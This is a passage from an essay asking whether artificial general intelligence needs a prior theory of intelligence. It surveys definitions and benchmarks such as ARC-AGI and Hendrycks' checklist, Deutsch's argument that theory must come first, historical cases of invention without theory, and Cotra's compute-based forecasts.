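He also built a series of tests, ARC-AGI, around the idea. In the third version, released in March 2026, the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Leading models scored below 1 per cent at first. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. That improvement came within six months, when OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the median human tester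 on 96 per cent of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

This result covers only part of Chollet's definition. The number of actions measures how much experience the model needed during the game, but not what it had already learned from trillions of tokens of training data. The definition's denominator includes that prior learning too, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

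Chollet has probably made the goal clearer by explaining why a very knowledgeable program might still lack something important. But his definition includes no threshold for success. A machine could learn very efficiently and still know too little to do anyone's job, while a less efficient one with enough training might do most jobs well.

### A checklist of human abilities

Psychologists have measured human intelligence for over a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using this work. The main exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which counts a machine as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

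Hendrycks and colleagues make this measurable with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed it by giving many people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory and give each one 10 per cent of the score, so that a total of 100 per cent means AGI. They divide each ability into narrower ones and adapt tests designed for people.

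| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (per cent)** | **27** | **57** |

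Reasoning is scored out of ten, with two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding other people's beliefs, one for planning and one for adaptation. GPT-5 lost two of the points for induction and the point for adaptation. One test of adaptation is a card game in which the player has to work out an unstated sorting rule when told only "right" or "wrong".

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the stronger models released since had no official scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it would score above 57 per cent, mainly because of better memory, but doubts that it would reach 100. He also suspects that a system could score 100 per cent without being an AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

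Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. They warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, because it could not store new memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to treating intelligence as a flat checklist for the same reason. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. If we instead took the geometric mean of the ten scores (the tenth root of their product), GPT-5's score would fall from 57 per cent to zero.

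It is also unclear whether a machine has to succeed in the way a person does. Current models partly make up for their poor long-term memory by rereading a large amount of text each time they answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks. They may be right about the method's limits, but if a machine with a good filing system did a year's work as well as a person, it would be odd to deny that it was generally intelligent because it lacked human-like memory.

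*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that drawing the checklist's ten abilities from earlier psychology has an important advantage, because nobody can quietly drop the ones a machine fails. It also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a machine that does well only when someone prompts it should count, and that covering ten domains is different from coping with new conditions.

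The score is a limited guide to how much work remains, because a point does not represent a fixed amount of work. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart and differ by 30 points. If the total kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing memories, and extrapolating from that score alone would imply that AGI will never arrive. The 43 points GPT-5 lacks could take one good idea or decades of research.

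People want different things from a definition of AGI, and this is the bigger obstacle to a shared target. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out economic value, while OpenAI's definition, as Todd quotes it, requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." DeepMind's researchers compare machines with the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Many people use no definition. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

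### A theorist's admission

An engineer could not work out what to build from any of these definitions. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has spent decades trying to develop a theory that engineers could build from. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) treats a mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system. His central practical idea, "cognitive synergy", is that a system with limited computing power should combine several kinds of learning, such as logical inference and the evolution of programs, so that each can help when another gets stuck. To make this possible, they should all store knowledge in a common form.

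Goertzel has used these ideas to guide a series of software systems since 1997, and he believes the approach can lead to powerful AGI. Yet he concedes that nobody has a comprehensive theory of general intelligence that can guide AGI design as precisely as aerodynamics can guide aircraft design. His concession is somewhat more credible because he had every reason to claim otherwise. He also says that neither he nor anyone else has built a human-level system.

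He contrasts his own approach, which starts from theory and works towards systems, with the more common one of building stronger learning systems and explaining their behaviour afterwards. He considers Hutter and his students the best example of starting from theory, and says their work has produced some relatively practical prototypes. However, the systems that now lead the field came from the more common approach. Their designers borrowed loosely from neuroscience and used a good deal of mathematics, but did not derive the designs from an account of what a mind is.

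### Is there anything for a theory to be about?

Some sceptics think the search for a theory of intelligence is a mistake. Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, argues in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that nothing in mathematics or computer science corresponds to the word. He says we can't prove theorems about intelligence, compute limits on it or test for its presence. Abbreviations such as AGI sound more technical but have the same problem.

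Adams would rather talk about hardness, a concept from computational complexity theory. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, whatever the machine or method. One problem considered hard is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Nobody knows a method that is efficient for every such list, and nearly all experts believe none exists. These limits would also apply to a superintelligence. Adams mainly wants to argue against drastic restrictions on AI research. He thinks such restrictions should have a justification as rigorous as complexity theory.

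Adams overstates the case when he says there is nothing to prove theorems about. Hutter has proved many theorems about AIXI, including that it approaches optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Adams could fairly reply that few people mean Υ when they say "intelligence", but a word can refer to something real without having a technical definition. Doctors can tell that one patient is healthier than another without a theorem about health. Hardness can't replace intelligence in this debate. Human brains face the same mathematical limits as computers, so we can't infer from the existence of hard problems whether a machine could match a person.

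The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more interesting objection in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a GPT-3-era exchange. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single number called *g*, for general intelligence. Pinker defends IQ tests as a way of comparing people, but he thinks *g* is irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better suspension and sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and it would be silly to extrapolate it to a "supervehicle".

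Pinker adds that old programs could already beat people at many parts of an IQ test, such as remembering strings of digits, but that this didn't help anyone cure cancer. He thinks there are only particular mechanisms, such as search and pattern matching, and that merging them into one quantity called intelligence explains nothing. He compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. We can list them and would recognise them, but there is no single thing called "superpower" for a scientist to discover.

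Aaronson first replies that Pinker has changed the subject. If we would recognise a superintelligence when we saw one, the concept is coherent, and the remaining question is whether anyone can build it. In his better reply, he points out that a computer can play music, send messages, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations, even though these abilities seem to have nothing in common. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of such a device. Each ability was indeed a huge challenge, but the sceptic would have been wrong to think that combining them made no sense.

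This shows that abilities that look unrelated can have a common source, but it doesn't show that intelligence has one. For computers, there was also a theory that explained the common source. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that a single machine, given the right instructions, could carry out any calculation that any other machine of the kind he described could. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the abilities that make up human intelligence.

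Pinker's question about the IQ of GPT-3 also has less force now in one respect. He expected successes to come from engineering directed at each problem, and for driving they largely have. But the same language model can now write programs, translate and prove theorems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that found that the abilities of AI systems are strongly correlated with the computation used to train them. So something like *g* does exist among machines. Pinker could answer that this is just another overall rating, which shows only that systems with more training are better at most things. That answer is reasonable, but even if it is right, a developer can improve many abilities together without a separate theory of each one.

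### What theorists can explain about deep learning

Even without a theory of intelligence, engineers could also use a theory of how neural networks learn to predict what more training will achieve. Goertzel recalls that fairly useful theory about neural networks existed for decades before the networks did much of practical interest. Since then practice has overtaken theory, though theorists have explained some of what engineers observe.

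One well-understood regularity in gradient descent concerns the step size η. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training ought to fail. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks often train successfully with the curvature hovering around 2/η. In 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues explained why. Overshooting pushes the parameters towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down.

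Theorists have also made progress on why large networks do more than memorise. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels perfectly. Networks of the same design do well on new images after training on correct labels, so a limited capacity to memorise can't be the reason. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that older theory already covers this. A large network can represent very complicated rules, but training favours simple rules that fit the data. One of the results he relies on is a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

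error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained network, n is the number of independent training examples, and the error is the proportion of wrong answers. Nobody can compute K, but the size of any compressed file of the network is an upper limit on it. If a network trained on 100 million examples compresses to a million bits, we can be 99 per cent sure that its error rate on new data is at most about 6 percentage points above its error rate in training.

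This turns Occam's razor into a theorem, but it explains little about general intelligence. An engineer has to train the network before finding out how far it compresses. The guarantee also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, but people expect a general intelligence to cope with situations unlike those in its training.

Scaling laws are harder to explain. The error of a language model falls smoothly as its developers add parameters, data and computation, and several theories could account for this. Some start from the geometry of the data. Others assume that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, starts from the observation that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. The paper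 predicts that the error from this interference is inversely proportional to the network's width, and finds that real language models roughly follow this pattern. Theorists have not settled on one explanation, and developers still normally train small models to measure how fast the error falls.

Theory has contributed a little to design as well. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used the mathematics of very wide networks to work out how to adjust training settings as a network grows, so that those tuned on a small network also work for a large one. In 2022 they tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used the results to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which outperformed the original. The method is useful, but it applies to a network whose basic design came from experiment.

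We can predict quite well that a larger model will be better at predicting text, but nobody can derive from this what else it will be able to do. For example, we can't derive whether it will be able to run a project for a month, or how large it would have to be to do so. Theorists also can't fully explain why training a network to predict text teaches it to solve new problems.

Current theory does only the first of the four jobs reasonably well. Several definitions would let us judge whether a machine had reached human level, though people disagree about which to use. Theory offers some help with choosing training settings but doesn't provide a design for a general intelligence. Developers can predict a model's error from its resources, mostly with formulas fitted to experiments, but they can't predict its abilities in the same way. We also have no way to measure how much work remains. The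 sceptic is right that AGI lacks the kind of theory that spaceflight has.

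## Does a theory have to come before the machine?

Even if AGI lacks a theory, engineers might still build it, since plenty of useful things worked before anyone could explain them. The sceptic's case is much stronger if nobody can build general intelligence before explaining it. The best-known defender of this view is the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation.

### Deutsch's argument

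Deutsch set out the argument in *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. He is certain that AGI is possible. In the abridged version from the Oxford Martin School (2012), he begins with the universality of computation: given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object to any level of detail. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do everything a brain does. The philosopher John Searle had objected that people always compare the mind to the latest machine, and once compared it to steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch answers that universality follows from the known laws of physics, so it is not a metaphor.

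Deutsch thinks people differ from everything else we know of because they create new explanations, such as why apples fall or why there are infinitely many prime numbers. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by deriving them from observations. For example, Deutsch had seen the year begin with 19 on thousands of days in a row, but he expected it to change to 20 because he understood how people number years. A mind that merely expected the future to resemble the past would have been surprised by the change.

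Deutsch argues that nobody can specify an AGI by its outputs, as programmers normally can with other programs. A program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit must turn 100 into 212, since F = 1.8 × C + 32, and a customer can check this without looking at the code. But if the customer wants a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps to hold galaxies together, they could list the acceptable answers only after making the discovery themselves.

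Deutsch also doesn't think programmers could find an AGI by testing many candidates and keeping the best. The test would need a judge who can recognise thinking, and an automatic judge would have to be an AGI itself. Human judges wouldn't solve the problem, because a program that fools a judge for longer isn't necessarily closer to being a person, as he points out in his 2019 book chapter *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. A thinking being must also be free to reject the goals that others set for it, and he doubts that anyone could test for that. He imagines a school with compulsory lessons in disobedience, where pupils would be obeying by attending. He concludes that AGI researchers will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

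Deutsch argues that the only way left to build a general intelligence is to work out how people create explanations and then write a program that does the same. He compares trying to build one without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough. He considers the missing understanding a matter of philosophy rather than computer science or brain research.

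He leaves open that human-level general intelligence could come soon. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, yet human DNA differs very little from that of chimpanzees, so perhaps we lack only a single idea. This inference is weak because the small genetic difference might only complete a mechanism that both species mostly share, and a programmer would have to build the whole mechanism.

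### What he says about language models

Deutsch has not changed his mind since chatbots arrived. In Sana's 2025 podcast *David Deutsch*, he says that LLMs are very useful and let him write perhaps twice as fast. He thinks they are heading in a great direction, but "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. In the December 2025 Spectator interview *David Deutsch*, Colwell reports that he thinks the industry is "nowhere near" AGI and that existing LLMs are not the way to get there.

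In his 2019 chapter, Deutsch explains why he calls the direction opposite. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a different game. Deutsch believes developers improve AI by removing this freedom. In the podcast, he gives the example of gardeners, who have no fixed idea of the garden they want and keep revising their idea as they work.

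This argument confuses the standard that developers use in training with the aims of the resulting system. Natural selection applied a fixed standard, reproduction, to our ancestors, yet people take up chess and gardening. A network trained towards one objective may therefore still be able to pursue others.

When the podcast's host asked what a sign of progress towards AGI would be, Deutsch said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not something in a machine. He said a program with the property the theory described would be an AGI.

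SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a public conversation on 24 September 2025 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put a harder case to David Deutsch. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch replied that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

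The two answers are hard to reconcile. If GPT-8 were a language model like today's, its makers would have produced an AGI without a theory of how it thinks. Deutsch presumably expects this will never happen. But he has named something that would convince him, so his claim that a theory must come first could be disproved by building a machine.

### The people who could not explain addition

A parable from 2007 makes a similar case without relying on Popper. In it, people have evolved the ability to add but don't know how they do it. Their experts build calculators by typing in sums one at a time, so a calculator that covers 0 to 100 gives the right answer to 7 + 6 but shows an error for 200 + 200. Philosophers say the machine only simulates addition, and experts expect to need at least a century to match a twelve-year-old.

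Trying to build general intelligence without a theory of it can be compared to trying to build a calculator without understanding addition. In this analogy, nobody tries to find out what addition is. Some people want a machine that reads millions of sums on the internet, some are waiting for a computer as powerful as the brain, and others would train a neural network without worrying about how it works.

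Addition tables show how much that discovery would help. A table of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 100 has 101², or 10,201, entries, and a table for ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰. Someone who knows how to add column by column needs only the sum of each pair of digits, with and without a carried 1. Those 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries are enough for numbers of any length.

Clever attempts to solve a problem without understanding it usually fail, because people who don't understand the problem can't see the obstacles either. Nobody can prove that the next attempt will fail, but that is no reason to expect it to succeed.

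One of the plans the parable mocks has since worked, at least on a small scale. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small neural network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 comes to 7. There are 113², or 12,769, possible sums, and the network trained on about 30 per cent of them. It memorised these first and much later began to get the others right as well. When the researchers took the network apart, they found that it was turning each number into angles on a circle and combining them with rules such as:

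cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Nobody had programmed this method into the network, and the researchers worked it out only afterwards.

The network handles a fixed set of numbers, so it has not learned a fully general method like column addition. The researchers also knew what addition was, but they used that knowledge in training only to supply correct answers, which the people in the parable could have obtained by counting sheep.

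### Writing a mind and training one

Deutsch's argument and the parable's moral are most convincing when programmers write each ability into a program themselves. Neural network developers leave that work to gradient descent. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau, who studies trained networks, still calls their inner workings one of the mysteries of AI.

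The researcher Steven Byrnes drew a similar distinction in 2020, arguing that building a brain-like AI is far easier than understanding the brain. A full explanation of an adult's brain would have to cover both its way of learning and everything the person has learned, but an engineer needs only the way of learning. In artificial networks, similarly, a programmer can write the code that trains a language model in a few hundred lines, while the trained model may have hundreds of billions of parameters.

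Byrnes thinks theorists still have to find a sufficiently powerful learning method, and that researchers could find the one the brain uses by studying the brain. But explaining how a mind learns is a much smaller job than explaining everything it can do.

Training needs a measure of success, but the measure doesn't have to describe the ability that developers want. The error in predicting text is as well defined as the error in converting a temperature. The formula for that error doesn't mention translation, yet models learn to translate because this helps them predict text that contains translations. Deutsch could reply that nobody has a measure of success for new explanations, but training may not need one. If creating explanations helped enough with prediction, or with some other task that developers can score, training could produce that ability too, and Deutsch's argument can't rule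 this out in advance.

People can also check many answers that they could not have listed in advance. Software can verify a mathematical proof that nobody had thought of before, and a program could compare a proposed account of dark matter with the measured movements of galaxies. Many bad theories also fit the data, as Deutsch would rightly say, but his customer might still recognise a promising explanation without being able to write down the right one.

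Universality, the first step in Deutsch's argument, also allows for a machine that comes before the theory. If a computer can imitate a brain in any detail, a sufficiently exact copy of a particular brain would think, even if its makers understood only how neurons work and not how people create explanations. Deutsch also considers evolving AGIs from simpler programs in a virtual world, as people evolved in nature. He doesn't say this would fail, but he objects that if it succeeded it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because of the suffering it would probably involve.

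Despite his own long search for a theory, Goertzel disagreed with Deutsch in a 2012 reply. He agreed that AGI was possible, but he didn't think bad philosophy was holding it back. He blamed slow computers, a lack of money, and the difficulty of getting many different components to work together in one system. AI systems have since improved greatly as spending and computing power have grown, which supports the first two explanations. The third has less support so far, because the systems that improved most learn a wide range of abilities in a single network.

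### Steam engines and aeroplanes

Much of the appeal of Deutsch's conclusion comes from a more general belief that engineers can't build what they don't understand. The history of technology has clear examples for and against this belief.

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands, in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Natural philosophers had studied air pressure in the previous century, but nobody had a theory of how engines turn heat into work. The French engineer Sadi Carnot supplied the beginnings of one in 1824, when he showed that the temperatures between which an engine operates limit how much work it can do. In modern terms:

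maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

An engine with steam at 100 °C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 degrees above) can turn at most 1 − 303/373, or 19 per cent, of the heat it receives into work.

Newcomen's engines converted only about half a per cent of the coal's energy into work. In the 1760s James Watt noticed that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after each jet of cold water, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. His engines reached 2 per cent or more. By the 1830s the best pumping engines in Cornwall used higher-pressure steam and reached around 10 per cent. Very few engineers had read Carnot by then, but the Cornish engineers had good measurements. From 1811 a monthly report listed how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal, so mine owners could see whose engine was best and other engineers could copy it.

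The Wright brothers also relied on measurement. In the summer of 1901 their glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. That autumn they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box about six feet long and tested up to 200 model wings in it. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, which flew well. Their powered aeroplane flew on 17 December 1903.

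Physicists later explained lift by the circulation of air around the wing. In the simplest case:

lift per metre of wing = ρVΓ

- ρ is the density of the air.
- V is the speed of the wing through it.
- Γ is the strength of the circulation.

The mathematician Martin Kutta published an early version of this theory in 1902, and Nikolai Joukowsky published the general formula in 1906. Designers had no practical way to apply it to whole wings until Ludwig Prandtl's work during the First World War. The Wrights used none of this theory, but they had a rough formula for lift whose coefficients they could correct in the wind tunnel. They were also clear that controlling an aeroplane was as important as getting it into the air.

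### The bomb and the philosopher's stone

The fission bomb came from nuclear physics, not from improvements to ordinary explosives. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. If each fission causes k more on average, there are kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. The reaction dies out when k is less than 1. When k is 2, about 80 generations, or about a millionth of a second, are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram.

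Frisch and Peierls estimated that the lump would need to weigh about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. They had greatly overestimated how readily neutrons split the nuclei, but they were right that an aircraft could carry enough uranium for a bomb. This calculation and later ones persuaded governments to pay for factories to separate the uranium, and the United States spent about two billion dollars on the whole project. The physicists were so confident in the uranium design that its first full explosion was over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The plutonium bomb worked by a more difficult method, so they had tested it in New Mexico three weeks earlier.

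Alchemists tried to turn cheaper metals into gold for well over a thousand years. We now know that an atom of gold has 79 protons in its nucleus, while mercury has 80 and lead has 82. Changing that number typically takes millions of electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles). A furnace at 1,500 °C supplies about 0.15 electronvolts per atom, and chemical reactions release only a few. Some recipes turned metals yellow, which must have encouraged the alchemists, but none was any closer to working than the others. In 1941 physicists made radioactive gold by bombarding mercury with neutrons.

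The alchemists' trial and error did work on other problems. The ruler of Saxony held a young alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, captive in the hope that he would make gold. Böttger instead fired many mixtures of clay and minerals, and in about 1708 he helped discover how to make hard porcelain. Nobody at the time could have explained the chemistry. But furnaces could get hot enough to make porcelain, and each failed pot gave some indication of whether the mixture was improving.

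### When trial can replace theory

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon used a safe to illustrate why that indication matters so much. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 10²⁰ combinations. A burglar who has no theory of the lock and tries combinations at random will need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar still needs no theory, but can set the dials one at a time and will need only about 500 attempts.

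| Project | Cost of a trial | Visible partial success | Small changes bring small gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Moderate, and a working engine earned its keep | Water raised per bushel of coal | Usually |
| Aeroplane | Low with gliders and model wings | Lift, control and length of glide | Usually |
| Fission bomb | Enormous, because of the fuel | Only with nuclear instruments and a theory to interpret them | No explosion below the critical mass |
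| Gold from other metals | Low | None, and some misleading signs | No |

Alchemy shows that easy trials are not enough, because people learn nothing from even a thousand years of them if every failure looks the same. With the atomic bomb, nobody would have even built the factories without a calculation showing that the fuel would explode. The four famous cases refute the rule that invention never works without theory, but they are not a representative sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

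Deutsch could answer that Newcomen and the Wrights knew a good deal. This is true, but almost every inventor starts with some theory, and AI developers have calculus, statistics and a century of computer science. If this kind of background knowledge is enough, AGI researchers may already have the theory they need. To maintain the objection, the sceptic has to demand a theory of intelligence itself, and the builders of engines and aeroplanes had nothing so complete at the corresponding stage.

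AI training mostly resembles steam and flight. Gradient descent uses a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect a network's error. It does this for all the parameters together, with about twice the computation of one ordinary run. Testing the parameters one at a time would take 100 billion runs for a single training step in a network with 100 billion parameters. Backpropagation is like getting a hint for every dial on Simon's safe at once about which way to turn it.

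Trials of whole designs are fairly cheap too, because developers can compare ideas on small networks before paying for a large one. The largest training runs are very expensive, but even a disappointing model is often good enough to sell, as inefficient steam engines were. By contrast, the first voyage of a constant-acceleration ship would use centuries of the world's energy, and a ship with half the necessary antimatter would not deliver half the benefit. Its builders would therefore need to calculate nearly everything in advance, so a missing theory would hinder them far more than it hinders the builders of AGI.

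Deutsch expects that we will know an AGI when we see one, but he thinks this will not help anyone create it. He would be right if developers got no sign that they were getting closer until they succeeded. Whether they get such a sign depends on what they measure. Steam engine builders could measure the water raised per bushel of coal, which was very close to what a mine owner wanted. Error in predicting text is much further from general intelligence, and a falling error could turn out to be misleading, as yellow metal was for alchemists trying to make gold. Some necessary ability might also have a threshold, as a chain reaction does, and give no sign until all its parts were in place.

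His argument is stronger for new scientific explanations, where useful feedback can take a very long time to arrive. Dwarkesh gives an extreme example in *Michael Nielsen*, a podcast interview with a pioneer of quantum computing. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. The Athenians rejected the idea because the stars should then appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see them do so. Astronomers first measured the shift in 1838.

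Developers can't wait two thousand years to score a network's explanation. Most scientists had accepted that the Earth moves long before the decisive measurement in 1838, because the idea explained so much else. People somehow learn to judge explanations before such measurements arrive, though most of what they practise on is much easier to check. If networks can likewise apply judgement learned on quickly checked problems to those that take much longer to check, developers may get a machine that creates explanations before anyone can explain how it does so. If networks can't do this, more training on what developers can score will not be enough, and Deutsch's missing theory may be needed.

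## What does the evolution of the human brain show?

Eight billion people are working examples of general intelligence, whereas we know only from equations that a voyage at 1 g is possible. The human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 10 to 20 watts, roughly what a small laptop uses. Natural selection produced it without a theory of intelligence.

The brain shows that physics allows general intelligence and that a generally intelligent system can run on little power, but not that the design is easy to find. Natural selection produced it after more than half a billion years of trial and error across a whole planet. If developers had to repeat that search, the finished system's low power use would be little help.

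### The cost of replaying evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to put a number on the search. She was working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her estimates, the evolution anchor, adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons:

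10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second each = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The number of seconds comes from the roughly 600 million years since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm with a few thousand connections between its neurons, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would together perform slightly less computation per second than the worms.

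Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Later runs are probably larger, but even one a hundred times the size would fall short of 10⁴¹ by a factor of two trillion. Today's AI chips perform about 10¹² operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would take 10²⁹ joules, or about 170 million years of the world's energy supply. The fuel for a 100-tonne ship to Alpha Centauri holds 590 years of that supply. If building AGI required this much search, it would belong in the same category as the starship. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* cites an estimate by the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

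The figure of 10⁴¹ also depends on what one counts. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists the alternatives. Simulating every atom in the bodies of all the animals and their surroundings would take at least 10⁶⁰ FLOP. An estimate based on the energy the Earth receives from the Sun is 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, objects that Cotra counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. One reply to him estimates how much the environment might need. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so if the environment gets 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per simulated second, less than half of what the brains use, each 10-by-10-metre square would have nearly 10¹² FLOP per second, about as much as a good graphics card. That might be enough, but giving each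 worm a simulation of similar quality would multiply the total computation by about ten million. Nobody knows how detailed a simulated environment has to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

### Why training might need far less

Natural selection is a slow way to search. It acts only on how many descendants an animal leaves over its whole life, which depends heavily on luck. Gradient descent computes a correction for every parameter from every batch of text. Developers also don't need to sustain a population of 10²¹ worms until a more intelligent animal evolves.

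Human data gives AI developers another advantage over evolution. Our ancestors had no examples of human intelligence to copy, but a language model trains on trillions of words written by people who already have it. The model can learn arithmetic or the rules of argument from this text without rediscovering them.

Cotra therefore gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent. Her other estimates start from the brain or the genome and adjust for how much less efficient she expected machines to be.

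| Starting point | Median training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

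The lifetime estimate starts from a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because machines need much more data than people. A person would take about a hundred lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. She then raised the estimate again because some company would probably have succeeded already if so little computation were enough.

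The large differences between the three brain-sized networks come from what Cotra calls the horizon, which is how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for running a company, and each lesson would then use years' worth of computation. Most useful work mixes short and long lessons, and the average length depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest lessons, the same share of what remains goes to lessons ten times as long, and so on. Lowering that share from 80 per cent to 20 per cent lengthens the average lesson from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

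The estimates span 13 orders of magnitude, from a cost that companies could perhaps afford within a few years to one that nobody could. Cotra had to average her guesses because we have no theory of intelligence from which to work out where in this range the answer lies.

### How the forecast has held up

Her average implied a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, as the writer Scott Alexander reported in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. In his February 2026 follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he thinks Cotra was right about most of what her critics attacked. AI improved mainly because companies used more computation, and it improved fairly smoothly. She also came close on how much they would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper.

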